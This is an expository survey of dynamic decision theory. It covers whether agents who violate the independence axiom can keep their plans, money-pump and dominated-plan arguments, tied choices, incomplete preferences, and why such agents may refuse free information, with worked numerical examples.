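Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, ask what happens if an agent works backwards in this way and uses the same type of theory throughout. Such an agent satisfies separability and keeps its plans in the tree it faces. They add a condition called sequential consistency, which requires that if the agent uses one type of theory at every node, the values it gives to whole plans also fit that type.

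In Buchak's rank-dependent theory, the weight of an outcome depends on the probabilities and on the order of the outcomes from best to worst, but not on the distances between them. An agent that uses the risk function p² at every stage fails Sarin and Wakker's condition. For example, suppose a coin toss leads to an even chance of $100 or nothing if it lands heads, and an even chance of $50 or $10 if it lands tails. By itself, the heads gamble is worth 25 and the tails gamble 20.

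Before the toss, the better branch gets a weight of ¼ and the worse branch ¾. Heads is better, so the $100 prize has an overall weight of ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. If that prize is reduced to $60, the heads gamble is worth only 15, so heads becomes the worse branch and the top prize has a weight of ¾ × ¼ = 3/16. The weight of the top prize has tripled although the order of the four prizes hasn't changed, which no rank-dependent theory of the whole plan allows.

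Sarin and Wakker prove that a rank-dependent agent avoids the problem only if it treats the toss as an expected utility maximiser would. Each branch then has a weight of ½, and the top prize has a weight of ⅛ in both cases. The agent can still use p² after the toss. Other types of theory face different limits:

| Type of theory | Where the agent can depart from expected utility |
|---|---|
| Rank-dependent | Only in the last stage |
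| Betweenness: if two gambles are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good | Only in the first stage |
| Weighted utility: an outcome's weight depends on the outcome as well as its probability | Nowhere |
| Multiple priors: the agent considers several sets of probabilities and goes by the least favourable | In every stage |

An agent with multiple priors must use the same utility function throughout, and the probabilities it considers for the whole tree must include every combination of those it considers at the separate nodes.

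The limit is severe for the agent with the coin. To meet it, the agent would have to value the plan to gamble at ½ × 420 + ½ × 268.8 = 344.4 and the safe plan at 360. It would then choose the safe plan without conflict, but it would be indifferent to risk in the toss and cautious about the draw that follows, even though coming first doesn't make the toss less risky.

Sarin and Wakker accept that anyone who dislikes these limits can treat them as an argument for expected utility. But the limits depend on sequential consistency. An agent that requires only a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of plans, with larger prizes ranked higher, can work backwards with any such ranking at each stage. So the theorem restricts particular theories more than it restricts violations of independence in general. Sarin and Wakker also apply their conditions to one tree at a time, so an agent could work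 backwards in some problems without committing to do so in all.

### When chances matter for their own sake

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the principle to give up depends on why the agent violates independence. They suggest that people can value chances (objective probabilities, not the agent's degrees of belief) for their own sake as well as for what they lead to, and that each further increase in a chance can be worth less than the last, as it was for the two children.

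In one of their examples, a decision maker can give something to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, in which case the winner benefits slightly less. Suppose the winner's benefit is a tenth smaller, and value chances as before. The toss is then worth 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.35, compared with 1 for the outright gift. Once the coin has landed, the choice is between 0.9 for the winner and 1 for the person who was not in the toss. A decision maker who looked only ahead would ignore the result and give to that person, and one who foresaw this would never toss the coin.

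Bradley and Stefánsson find this conclusion too pessimistic, since people regularly settle things fairly by tossing coins. On their account, both people benefit from having a chance, and the loser keeps part of that benefit unless the decision maker overrules the coin. The decision maker therefore has a reason to respect the result after the toss, and can foresee this. Separability fails because the reason depends on a chance that the decision maker gave someone in the past.

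A critic can deny that the loser gains anything from having had a chance to win. Fair treatment may still be good even if it makes nobody better off, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on the loser's welfare. But it does require chances, or their fair distribution, to have some value beyond the prizes they lead to.

The Allais preferences have other reasons behind them. Someone may want to avoid the regret of losing a prize they could have had for certain, or may care more about eliminating a risk than about reducing it by the same amount. When the choices unfold in two steps, as in Raiffa's argument, and this person knows their ticket is among the first 34, taking the $2,400 removes all risk and regret, whether the other tickets would have paid $2,400 or nothing. They therefore have no reason to choose differently in the two cases.

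Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that this person should plan to take the $2,400 in both versions. If the person has to choose before learning anything, and the other tickets pay nothing, no prize is certain and they may reasonably prefer the riskier option. This person satisfies separability and carries out their plans but violates reduction, because they value the same final probabilities differently depending on what they will know when they choose. Hill (2020) likewise argues that the usual definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one removes the conflict with theories other than expected utility.

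This reasoning explains stages better than the raffle example did. A new stage matters because the agent learns something before it has to choose, not because someone has divided a process into steps. The reasoning also supports Machina's rule for the mother but not for the agent with the coin, because after tails that agent can remove all remaining risk by taking the $300 without depriving anyone of a fair chance.

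### Whether to drop the axiom

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from the other postulates before János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed a geometry without it. The essay argues that Hammond's premises are sufficient but not necessary to protect an agent from exploitation, because an agent that gives up separability and sticks to its plan cannot be persuaded to switch halfway. One reader accepted that the axiom can be dropped but replied that the essay gives little reason to drop it. To give one, it would need to show that agents who violate independence choose better, or at least have good reasons for their choices.

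Its main attempt draws on ergodicity economics, the physicist Ole Peters's proposal that an agent should maximise the growth rate of its wealth over time. Suppose each round of a game is equally likely to increase your wealth by 50% or reduce it by 40%. Average wealth rises by 5% a round, but one gain and one loss leave you with 90% of what you had (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). If you keep betting everything you own, you will almost certainly lose nearly all of it.

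Refusing this game is sensible, but it does not violate independence. Another reader pointed out that an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth also refuses. The essay replied that the growth rule differs from logarithmic utility when bets add or subtract fixed amounts, because the growth rule then becomes neutral towards risk. The reader answered that being neutral towards a bet that could lose you half your wealth is a poor way to make your wealth grow.

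The essay's defence of the Allais preferences has a similar weakness. It argues that an agent with a large safety net can take more risk, so the part that two gambles share should affect the choice between them. But in the Allais choices people do the reverse, playing safe when the shared tickets pay a large prize and taking the risk when those tickets pay nothing.

The essay also cites updateless choice as support. It quotes Scott Garrabrant, who objects that every argument for expected utility assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities once an observation rules them out. This describes separability well, but an updateless agent can reject separability and still rank whole policies by their expected utility. Such an agent satisfies independence, so its success would not be an argument against the axiom.

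The reader who asked for a reason also objected that an agent violating separability chooses an option it likes less than another. Gustafsson makes the same objection to resolute choice. It does not apply to Machina's agent, which prefers the gamble once the coin has landed tails. But that agent still has to explain why a prize it can no longer win should make the gamble more attractive, and it has no answer as good as the mother's.

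## Sure losses and dominated plans

Some defenders of expected utility theory argue that agents who violate the independence axiom can lose money for certain, and that no rational agent would let this happen. Philosophers first used this kind of argument against preferences that run in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example from 1955, in which a dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more, so you slip the dean $20 to change the contract. But you would rather still be an associate professor at $5,500, which carries more prestige for a little less money, and you prefer the full professorship to that for the same reason. After two more payments of $20, you have your original contract back and are $60 poorer.

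Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. It counts against your preferences only if you know about all the trades beforehand, since anyone can lose money to someone who is better informed.

### Exploiting a naive agent

A naive agent is just as easy to exploit in the coin example. Suppose it holds the safe plan, which pays $420 after heads and $300 after tails. Before the toss, someone offers to swap this for the plan to gamble after tails, for a $5 fee. The agent values the safe plan at 330 and the gamble plan, less the fee, at 335.2, so it accepts. If the coin lands tails, the same person offers to swap the gamble back for the $300, for another $5. The agent now values the gamble at 268.8 and the $300 at 300, so it pays again.

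| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | $420 | $300 |
| Accept both trades | $415 | $290 |

The exploiter knows no more about the coin than the agent does, and can announce both offers in advance. A naive agent overlooks only what it will want if the coin lands tails.

An agent can also suffer a sure loss without an exploiter. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, describes an agent with an 11% chance of being offered a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent will get an extra $10, whatever happens, if it commits now to choosing the million. A naive agent with the Allais preferences refuses, because it plans to try for the $5 million. But if the choice comes up, it takes the million anyway. Whether or not the choice comes up, it ends up with $10 less than if it had committed.

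The agent might protect itself by disliking exploitation for its own sake. After tails, it could refuse to pay the second $5 because it would have paid twice to end up where it started. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this defence, because the first $5 is gone whatever the agent does next and should not affect its choice. But if the agent refuses, it keeps the gamble, as it planned to. Its dislike of exploitation has the same effect as resolve, and whether it is rational depends on the arguments about resolve.

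A sophisticated agent with the same preferences foresees the second payment and refuses the first trade. The example therefore shows that naivety is costly for an agent that violates independence, but not that violating independence is irrational.

### Paying to be bound to a plan

Foresight does not protect the agent from every loss. In the coin example, a sophisticated agent will pay an entrepreneur $5, or anything up to $10.20, to bind it to a gamble it could have taken for free, so the plan it chooses is dominated.

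We can set out the argument against such an agent as follows:

1. An agent that violates independence will choose a dominated plan in some decision trees, even if it foresees its own choices.
2. It is irrational to choose a dominated plan.
3. Preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation.
4. Therefore, it is irrational to violate independence.

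The first premise assumes separability, since a resolute agent would gamble without paying anyone. Given the third, the agent cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody has ever offered to bind it. If the argument works, the agent's preferences are at fault whether or not it ever pays the fee.

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. In the defence Rabinowicz presents, the sophisticated agent can admit that its plan is dominated but reply that the better plan is not executable. After tails it would take the $300, so it would never end up gambling unbound. The agent has no reason to regret passing over a plan it could not have carried out.

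A critic will answer that only the agent's own preferences stand in its way, since nobody else would stop it from gambling after tails. We may sympathise with someone who complains about having to pay a guard to keep them out of their own savings, and still think something is wrong with how they handle money.

This answer is fair, but it moves the criticism away from the decision to be bound. Given what the agent will do after tails, paying $5 is its best option. The fault would have to lie in the combination of wanting the gamble before the toss and the $300 afterwards, and the argument was supposed to settle whether that combination is irrational.

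The second premise is most convincing when the agent could have carried out the better plan. Nobody should pay for something they would otherwise have got for free. But as long as a sophisticated agent prefers dominating plans to dominated ones, it does not do this, because it always picks the best plan it can carry out. The premise therefore counts against such an agent only if it also covers better plans that the agent would have abandoned.

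The agent faces another problem, which involves only plans it would carry out. Suppose it pays the $5. If the coin lands heads, it has $415 and wishes it had kept its money. If the coin lands tails, it has a gamble it values at 263.8 after the fee, and wishes it had stayed free to take the $300. So when it pays, it knows it will regret paying as soon as the coin lands. Rabinowicz finds this awkward but thinks the agent can tolerate it. As Edward McClennen points out, the regret need not last. If the agent wins the gamble, it has $415, whereas it would have had only $300 if it had stayed free.

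### Expected utility maximisers who pay too

Agents who satisfy independence also choose dominated plans if their preferences change over time. In the 6-or-10 example, the agent will pay to bind itself to wait for the larger reward. At a price of 3, it ends up with 7 on day 2. It could have waited without being bound and received 10 on the same day. The example involves no uncertainty, and we can assume that the agent maximises expected utility at each date, using its utilities on that date.

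If choosing a dominated plan is always irrational, this agent's preferences are irrational too. Some people would accept that, because they already think it irrational to give immediate rewards so much extra weight. But by the same argument, Ulysses is irrational, because he goes home humiliated when he was free to go home without humiliation. Before he sails, he can do nothing about how the song will affect him, so it would be odd to call him irrational for accepting the humiliation of being tied up.

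A defender of independence can restrict the second premise to agents whose tastes stay the same. The premise then no longer applies to Ulysses, whose loss results from a change the song causes in his tastes, but it still applies to the agent with the coin, whose attitude to risk is the same throughout. Satisfying independence has an advantage here. If an expected utility maximiser's tastes do not change and it updates its probabilities in the standard way, it keeps its plans in any finite tree and never needs to pay anyone to bind it.

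It is less clear that lacking the advantage is irrational. The restriction exempts Ulysses because he cannot help wanting to stay once he hears the song. The agent with the coin could also say that it cannot help wanting the $300 after tails, and that it finds nothing wrong with either of its preferences. The defender has to explain why a conflict between earlier and later preferences is a mistake when it comes from the agent's attitude to risk, if it is only a misfortune when a song causes it.

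The philosopher R. A. Briggs used the dominated-plan argument in 2015 against Lara Buchak's theory, which allows the coin agent's preferences. Briggs also argued that people who follow the theory lose a useful way of simplifying decisions. An expected utility maximiser choosing between the two plans can ignore the prize for heads, because both plans share it. Buchak's agent has to know that prize, because the agent prefers to gamble if heads pays $420 and to play safe if heads pays nothing. Buchak replied that these arguments do not show that such agents are irrational, but accepted that the arguments reveal some drawbacks of the theory.

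That seems the right way to describe the need to pay for binding. The size of the cost depends on how often the agent meets such trees, and an agent that cares about the overall shape of its risks may think the cost worth bearing. When the agent pays the fee, it ranks doing so above the only other plan it can carry out.

Another objection to money pumps is that they condemn expected utility maximisers even if their tastes never change. Suppose someone keeps offering you a little more money, without end, but if you accept every offer you must return it all and pay a penalty. At each step, accepting one more offer and then stopping is better than stopping now. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that you cannot be rationally required to accept every offer, because a person with foresight would see where that leads and refuse the first. Wherever you stop, you still miss a larger sum. The book therefore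 counts paying for what you could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a gain. This reply works for endless decision trees, but not for the 6-or-10 example, where the agent pays for something it could have had for free.

### Sure-loss arguments with weaker premises

Hammond's theorem excludes a sophisticated agent by requiring that its choices depend only on which gambles a tree makes available. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticises this argument and offers a related one based on sure losses, which she thinks serves Hammond's purpose better. A sophisticated agent can deny that trees with the same gambles are equivalent, but it presumably does not want to lose money, so the sure-loss argument gives it a reason to worry.

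*Money-Pump Arguments* develops a tree that it credits to Steele and to an earlier comment by Hammond. In the coin example, suppose that the agent already holds the plan to gamble. It can pay $5 to lock this in. If it does not, and the coin lands tails, someone will offer it $300 in exchange for the gamble. The agent knows that it would accept, so it pays the $5, although it could have kept what it had by refusing both offers. The argument needs these premises:

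- The agent foresees the choices it would make at later nodes.
- If it prefers one gamble to another, it would still do so after paying some small fee.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what lies ahead.
- It is irrational to pay for something that one could have kept for free by turning down every offer.
- The tree is possible, and rational preferences never force anyone to choose irrationally in a possible tree.

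The premise about foresight is less demanding than it looks, because the agent only has to predict what it would do at nodes it could reach without a mistake. This avoids the objection from critics of backward induction that it assumes agents will choose rationally even after they have done something irrational. If refusing to pay were rational, the agent could reach the choice after tails without making a mistake. The agent can therefore expect to choose rationally there, which means swapping the gamble for $300, and this prediction makes it rational to pay.

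However, the argument shows only that mixing two gambles with a third should never reverse a preference between them, which is weaker than the full independence axiom. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) invents a theory that satisfies this weaker condition but is not a form of expected utility theory. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and the value of a gamble is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that would be negative. A good outcome is then better than a neutral one. But if we mix each of them equally with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero, so the preference disappears without reversing.

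To rule this out, Gustafsson adds the premise that replacing a prize in a gamble with a worse one makes the gamble worse. Suppose that you prefer x to y but find their mixtures with z equally good. If x is replaced with a slightly worse prize, x⁻, that you still prefer to y, the mixture containing x⁻ is worse than the one containing y, so your preference reverses. This step also relies on completeness and transitivity.

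The Allais preferences need a different tree, because people can have them without any reversal of this kind. Someone might be indifferent between $2,400 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of $2,500, and still make both of the usual choices. People with the Allais preferences do violate the principle that changing a prize shared by two gambles should not reverse a preference between them. The agent with the coin violates it too, so we can use that agent in a numerical example of the money pump Gustafsson designed for such people.

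Suppose that a first coin decides whether heads on a second coin will pay $420 or nothing. If heads will pay $420, the agent holds the safe plan. If heads will pay nothing, it holds the plan to gamble. After the first toss, the agent can pay $2 to exchange its plan for the other one:

| Heads on the second coin pays | Plan the agent holds | Plan it can get for $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $420 | Safe, worth 330 | Gamble, worth 338.2 after the fee |
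| Nothing | Gamble, worth 67.2 | Safe, worth 73 after the fee |

The agent will pay in either case. Yet over both tosses, the exchange gives it the same chances of the same prizes, less $2. The agent foresees this, so before the first toss it would pay $1 to cancel the later offers. It makes all its choices before the second coin lands, so what it would want after tails doesn't affect the result.

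This argument assumes reduction, the principle that only the overall chances matter. An agent of Uzi Segal's kind values gambles in stages, so the argument need not apply to it. Suppose a single draw settles each plan once the first coin has landed, so that this agent values the plans as in the table. It likes the exchange after either result of the first toss, so before the toss it also likes the prospect of making it and does not pay the $1.

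Gustafsson also gives an argument that doesn't involve a fee. It assumes that an agent should never follow a plan, at any node, if it prefers another available plan. In the coin example, this rules out playing safe before the toss and gambling after tails. The agent has no third plan, so it must break the rule. A sophisticated agent will reject the rule, because it sees no point in preferring a plan it would abandon to one it would carry out. Ulysses would have to break the rule too. Before sailing he prefers to go home untied, so the rule forbids him to be tied to the mast or to plan to stay, and once he hears the song it forbids him to sail on.

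The same strategy works when nobody knows the probabilities. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) consider agents who would rather bet on a fair coin than on an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls. Suppose such an agent values a ticket that pays $100 on heads at $50, and one that pays $100 on tails the same, but values the equivalent tickets on red and on black at only $40 each. Someone will toss the coin, draw a ball, and announce whether the results "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

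A ticket on red pays exactly when a ticket on heads does if the results match, and exactly when a ticket on tails does if they do not. Suppose the agent still finds heads and tails equally good after hearing that the results do not match. It will then be indifferent between heads and red after either announcement, although it prefers heads beforehand. If it holds a ticket on heads and someone offers to swap it for a ticket on red plus $1 after the announcement, it will accept. Before the announcement, red plus $1 is worth only about $41 to it, so it would pay several dollars to avoid both the announcement and the offer and keep its ticket on heads, even though it could keep the ticket for free by refusing the offer.

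Elga and Gustafsson prove that the agent does not have to find heads and tails equally good. If it prefers tails after hearing that the results do not match, its preference between heads and red changes in the same way. If it prefers heads, its preference between tails and black changes instead. They assume very little about how the agent represents its uncertainty, so their result also covers theories that nobody has proposed yet. Their result contradicts an earlier claim by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that foresight protects such agents from dominated choices. It also answers Daniel Ellsberg, who sympathised with the agents and denied that they were "throwing away utility".

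The proof assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences and ignores possibilities that the announcement has ruled out. Machina's agent does not ignore them, and a resolute agent can keep its ticket on heads because it planned to. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that exploitability shows irrationality only with further arguments, including one that agents with suitable preferences cannot be exploited in the same way. Expected utility maximisers cannot be if their tastes stay fixed, but they can be if their tastes change.

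### Tied choices

For people who don't think sure losses matter, Steele turns to an argument by Teddy Seidenfeld. Theorists can weaken expected utility theory by giving up either independence or the requirement that agents rank all their options. In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) argued that, of the two, only giving up independence makes an agent's choices over time incoherent. The difficulty arises when the agent will be indifferent between two later options.

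In the coin example, suppose the agent can either stay free or pay $5 before the toss. If it pays and the coin lands tails, it can choose between the gamble and a sure sum. The gamble is then worth $263.80 to it after the fee. Let the sure sum also be $263.80 after the fee, so that the agent is indifferent between the two.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay free, then take the $300 | $420 | $300 | 330 |
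| Pay $5, then gamble | $415 | 80% chance of $415, otherwise lose $5 | 335.2 |
| Pay $5, then take the sure sum | $415 | $263.80 | 301.6 |

Seidenfeld assumes dynamic substitution, the principle that a plan remains acceptable if we replace one of its steps with another that the agent finds equally good at that node. If paying and then gambling is acceptable, so is paying and then taking the sure sum. But that plan is worse than staying free and taking the $300, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The agent can no longer reply that it could not carry out the better plan, because it would certainly take the $300.

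An agent that violates independence must therefore reject dynamic substitution. McClennen objected that little is lost by this, since the two principles are so similar that someone who doubts one shouldn't be expected to accept the other. Independence implies that if two gambles are equally good, then so are their mixtures with any third gamble. Dynamic substitution is much the same principle applied to the steps of a plan.

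Seidenfeld responded with a proof of dynamic substitution from assumptions that a sophisticated agent might be expected to accept. The agent works backwards, its preferences stay the same throughout the tree, and its choices from different sets of executable plans all reflect a single ranking. Rabinowicz answered that the proof depends on how an agent that works backwards should predict its choice at a tie, and considered three possibilities:

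- The agent expects to follow whatever plan it has started, as long as it has no reason to leave it. It can then pay the $5 and rely on itself to gamble, which gives it a plan worth 335.2.
- The agent treats its later choice as random, with each of the tied options equally likely. Paying is then worth about 311.7 to the agent in the coin example, so it stays free.
- The agent uses a more liberal test of which plans are executable.

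Rabinowicz argues that Seidenfeld's proof is invalid under the first two approaches. Under the third, an agent that violates independence has no reason to accept that its choices must reflect a single ranking. He and Seidenfeld were still debating the proof in 2000, when Rabinowicz published another reply, *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*.

Steele agrees that the argument depends on how to model choices between tied options, but finds it much more persuasive on this reading than its critics did. The tie is odd because a two-cent difference in the sure sum changes the value of paying the $5 by more than $33. If the sum were a cent lower, the agent would gamble after tails, and paying would lead to a plan worth 335.2. If it were a cent higher, the agent would take the sum, and paying would be worth about 301.6. By contrast, for an expected utility maximiser with fixed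 tastes, a tie at a later node is also a tie beforehand, so it does not matter how the agent breaks it.

The same is true of the agent with two utility functions, which satisfies independence but cannot rank all its options. If two later options are equally good on both functions, substituting one for the other in a plan leaves the plan equally good on both. This supports Seidenfeld's contrast between the two ways of weakening the theory. Hammond did not accept the contrast. His theorem derives both the ordering and independence from the same premises, and he defended both in his comment on Seidenfeld.

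### Abraham and incomplete preferences

Dynamic substitution applies only to options that the agent finds equally good. An agent that cannot rank its options faces a different problem, since it can end up with something worse than an option it had at the start. In John Broome's example, Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving his son. He may set out for the mountain and then turn back, which is worse than staying at home.

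Someone could make money from an agent of this kind. Take the person who cannot rank a flat by the sea against a flat near work, even if the rent of one changes by $10. They rent the flat by the sea, exchange it for the flat near work, and then accept an offer to move back at a rent $10 higher than they first paid. They had no preference against either exchange, but they now pay more for the flat they started with.

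Abraham's preferences allow but do not force him to take this course, whereas the agent with the coin strictly prefers to pay for binding. This difference matters for the argument that preferences are irrational if they force an agent to choose irrationally. In 2020 Gustafsson thought that arguments of this type probably could not establish completeness, but by 2022 *Money-Pump Arguments* included one that does, based on an extra principle of caution. The principle applies when you can either have something now or move on to a choice between a slightly worse version of it and something else that you do not prefer to the worse version. According to the principle, you should then take the first thing now.

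For Abraham, this means staying at home. The principle protects him from the worst combination, setting out and then turning back, but it also stops him from setting out to obey God, which he considers no worse than staying. If he is sure he would go on once he reached the mountain, it is hard to see why he should give up that option merely because his preferences would also permit him to turn back.

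Abraham could instead adopt a plan and follow it unless he comes to prefer something else. This takes less resolve than McClennen asks for, because Abraham never has to act against a preference. The agent with two utility functions can always protect itself in this way by choosing one of the functions and adopting a plan that maximises expected utility on it. At every later node, the rest of the plan still has the highest expected utility on that function, so no other option is better on both functions and the agent never prefers to leave its plan. If both functions assign more utility to more money, the plan is also not dominated.

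*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that if you have no preference between keeping to a plan and leaving it, leaving it does not seem irrational. Calling it irrational would mean letting an earlier decision determine what is rational now, which gives up separability. But an agent can keep to its plans in such cases out of habit, even if no principle of rationality requires it, and the habit is enough to avoid the loss. The habit would also solve Seidenfeld's problem, since the agent with the coin could rely on itself to gamble when the two options are tied. However, when the alternative after tails is $300, that agent strictly prefers to abandon its plan, so it would still have to pay the fee for binding.

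## Refusing free information

The agent with the coin would pay someone to bind it to its plan. It would also pay to avoid hearing how the coin landed until it had made its choice. This seems stranger, because it seems that free information could only help. That is true for an expected utility maximiser with stable tastes, and the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits Janina Hosiasson with a proof from 1931, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in notes from the 1920s.

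### Good's theorem

An agent can choose an act now, or look at some free evidence and then choose. Write p(s) for its probability for state s, p(e|s) for the probability of evidence e in that state, and u(a, s) for the utility of act a there. If it chooses now, its best act is worth

max_a Σ_s p(s) u(a, s) = max_a Σ_e Σ_s p(s) p(e|s) u(a, s).

The two sides are equal because, in any state, the probabilities of the possible pieces of evidence add up to 1.

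If the agent looks first and sees e, Bayes' rule gives state s the probability p(s)p(e|s)/p(e). The agent then picks the best act by these new probabilities. To value this beforehand, it weights each result by p(e), which cancels the denominator and leaves

Σ_e max_a Σ_s p(s) p(e|s) u(a, s).

The two values differ only in whether the agent picks one act for every possible piece of evidence or a separate act for each. Picking separately can't do worse, since the agent could pick the same act every time. It does better unless a single act is best whatever the agent sees.

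Suppose the student has played for a day and must decide whether to study the next day. If an easy and a hard exam are equally likely, playing again is worth 2.5 and studying is worth 2. If she can find out which exam is coming, she will play before an easy one and study for a hard one, a plan worth 3 on average. The information is worth 0.5 to her, because without it she would play again and get 2.5.

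Unreliable evidence is also worth having. Suppose she can only hear a rumour that is right 80% of the time. She would study if it pointed to a hard exam and play otherwise, which is worth 2.7. The rumour has a 40% chance of rightly leading her to study for a hard exam, which gains her 1, and a 10% chance of wrongly leading her to study for an easy one, which loses her 2.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes Paul Graves's extension of the theorem to experiences that shift an agent's probabilities without giving it a definite report, like a glimpse of something in poor light. The theorem still holds if the agent regards the coming shift as learning. This means that if it supposes its later probability for rain will be 70%, it is now 70% confident of rain on that supposition.

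### What the proof assumes

Looking must not change anything that matters to the decision. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello tells Abbott he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.

The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act given its new probabilities. Someone who expects a captor to make them believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows should refuse to look. A compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst act, should also refuse.

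A less obvious assumption is that the agent evaluates every act using the same probabilities for the states, as in the formulas above. Evidential decision theory instead uses probabilities conditional on the act, so an act counts as better if performing it would be good news. Skyrms shows that the theorem then fails in a version of Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. The experimenter has put $1 million in the opaque box if a psychological test predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

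Suppose that the test is right 90% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. An evidential decision theorist values taking only the opaque box at $900,000 and taking both boxes at $101,000. Now the experimenter offers a look inside the opaque box before the choice, and says that the test is just as reliable for people who look. After seeing the contents, the evidential decision theorist would take both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more. It therefore values looking at only $101,000 and declines the offer. Its tastes never change, but it would abandon a plan to take only the opaque box as soon as it looked.

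### When the agent will use the information differently

In the coin example, the agent can carry out the gamble plan, worth 340.2, if it makes its choice before the toss. If it hears the result first, it ends up with the safe plan, worth 330. A sophisticated agent would therefore pay up to $10.20 not to hear the result before choosing. Its plan is then dominated, as it is when the agent pays to be bound, because it could have heard the result for free and gambled anyway.

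A naive agent accepts the information, expecting to gamble after tails, but then plays safe and ends up with the plan worth 330. A resolute agent has no reason to refuse, since it will gamble whether or not it hears the result. An agent of Uzi Segal's kind, which gives up reduction and values gambles in stages, keeps its plans but may still refuse the information, so Good's theorem fails for it. If refusing means that a single draw settles everything, this agent values the gamble plan at 340.2, and values hearing the toss and playing safe at 330.

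*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) gives an example in which the information has the opposite effect on the choice. The agent again has the risk function p² and utility equal to dollars. It holds one of a hundred tickets and can take either $1,000 for certain or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. The gamble is worth 990.1, so the agent prefers the certain $1,000. But if it learned that its ticket was among the first eleven, the gamble would be worth about 1,653 and it would switch. Because it now values the gamble at $9.90 less than the certain $1,000, it would pay up to that much to avoid learning whether its ticket is among the first eleven.

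Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that every theory allowing violations of the sure-thing principle has cases in which a sophisticated agent would refuse free information. The information is harmful only because the agent will act on it with preferences that its present self does not share.

An expected utility maximiser whose tastes change can have the same problem. Take the agent that gives later rewards half weight. On day 1 it can have a reward of 6, or it can wait a day for a reward that is equally likely to be 17 or 9. If it knows nothing more by then, waiting counts as half of 13, or 6.5, and it waits. If it learns on day 1 which reward is coming, it still waits for 17 but takes the 6 when the alternative is 9. On day 0 it would rather have the 9. It therefore values choosing with the information at

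½ × (½ × 17 + ½ × 6) = 5.75,

and choosing without it at 6.5. The agent updates correctly and maximises expected utility on each day, but it would still rather not know. Siniscalchi notes that Carrillo and Mariotti described similar behaviour in 2000.

Any fault therefore lies in the conflict between the agent's earlier and later preferences, and refusing the information is not a further fault. The same is true when the agent pays to have its later choices restricted.

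### Buchak's defence

Lara Buchak accepts that agents who follow her theory will sometimes decline free evidence, and defends them. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that gathering more evidence is not always a rational means to one's ends, because the evidence may mislead, giving the agent good reason to choose an act that turns out worse than the one they would otherwise have chosen. The possible gains from evidence always make up for this risk for expected utility maximisers, but they may not for agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes.

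This fits the agent with the hundred tickets. If it holds ticket 1, the information leads it to give up $1,000 and end up with nothing. The chance of that is only one in a hundred, but the agent cares a great deal about keeping its guarantee. The coin example fits less well. There the information leads to the safer choice, and the agent gives up a guarantee of at least $300 by refusing the information. After tails, the gamble would have won four times out of five, so the information often misleads the agent in Buchak's sense, but the refusal is hard to describe as caution.

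Buchak also distinguishes what serves an agent's ends from what serves its interest in having accurate beliefs. Someone who declines evidence for practical reasons might still be failing as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that a defender of Buchak's theory cannot use this distinction to defend the claim that we always ought to look at free evidence. In their view, gathering evidence is good inquiry if it promotes accurate beliefs, and an agent that is cautious about everything else should be cautious about accuracy too.

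Suppose an agent is 50% confident of some claim, and the evidence will move its confidence to either 80% or 20%. The evidence has an 80% chance of bringing the agent's confidence closer to the truth and a 20% chance of moving it further away. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that, for a cautious agent, the risk of becoming less accurate can outweigh the likely improvement. They leave open whether this means that avoiding evidence can be good inquiry or that this kind of caution is irrational.

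### Ruling out a colour

So far the agents have known the probabilities. Many people also dislike unknown odds, as Daniel Ellsberg showed with an urn like Jaffray's, which holds 30 red balls and an unknown mixture of 60 black and yellow ones. Suppose that an agent values each bet by the least favourable mixture of balls, with utility equal to dollars:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
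| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 33.3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 66.7 |

The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The preferred bet in each pair has known odds. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn, and the pairs differ only in what that payment is.

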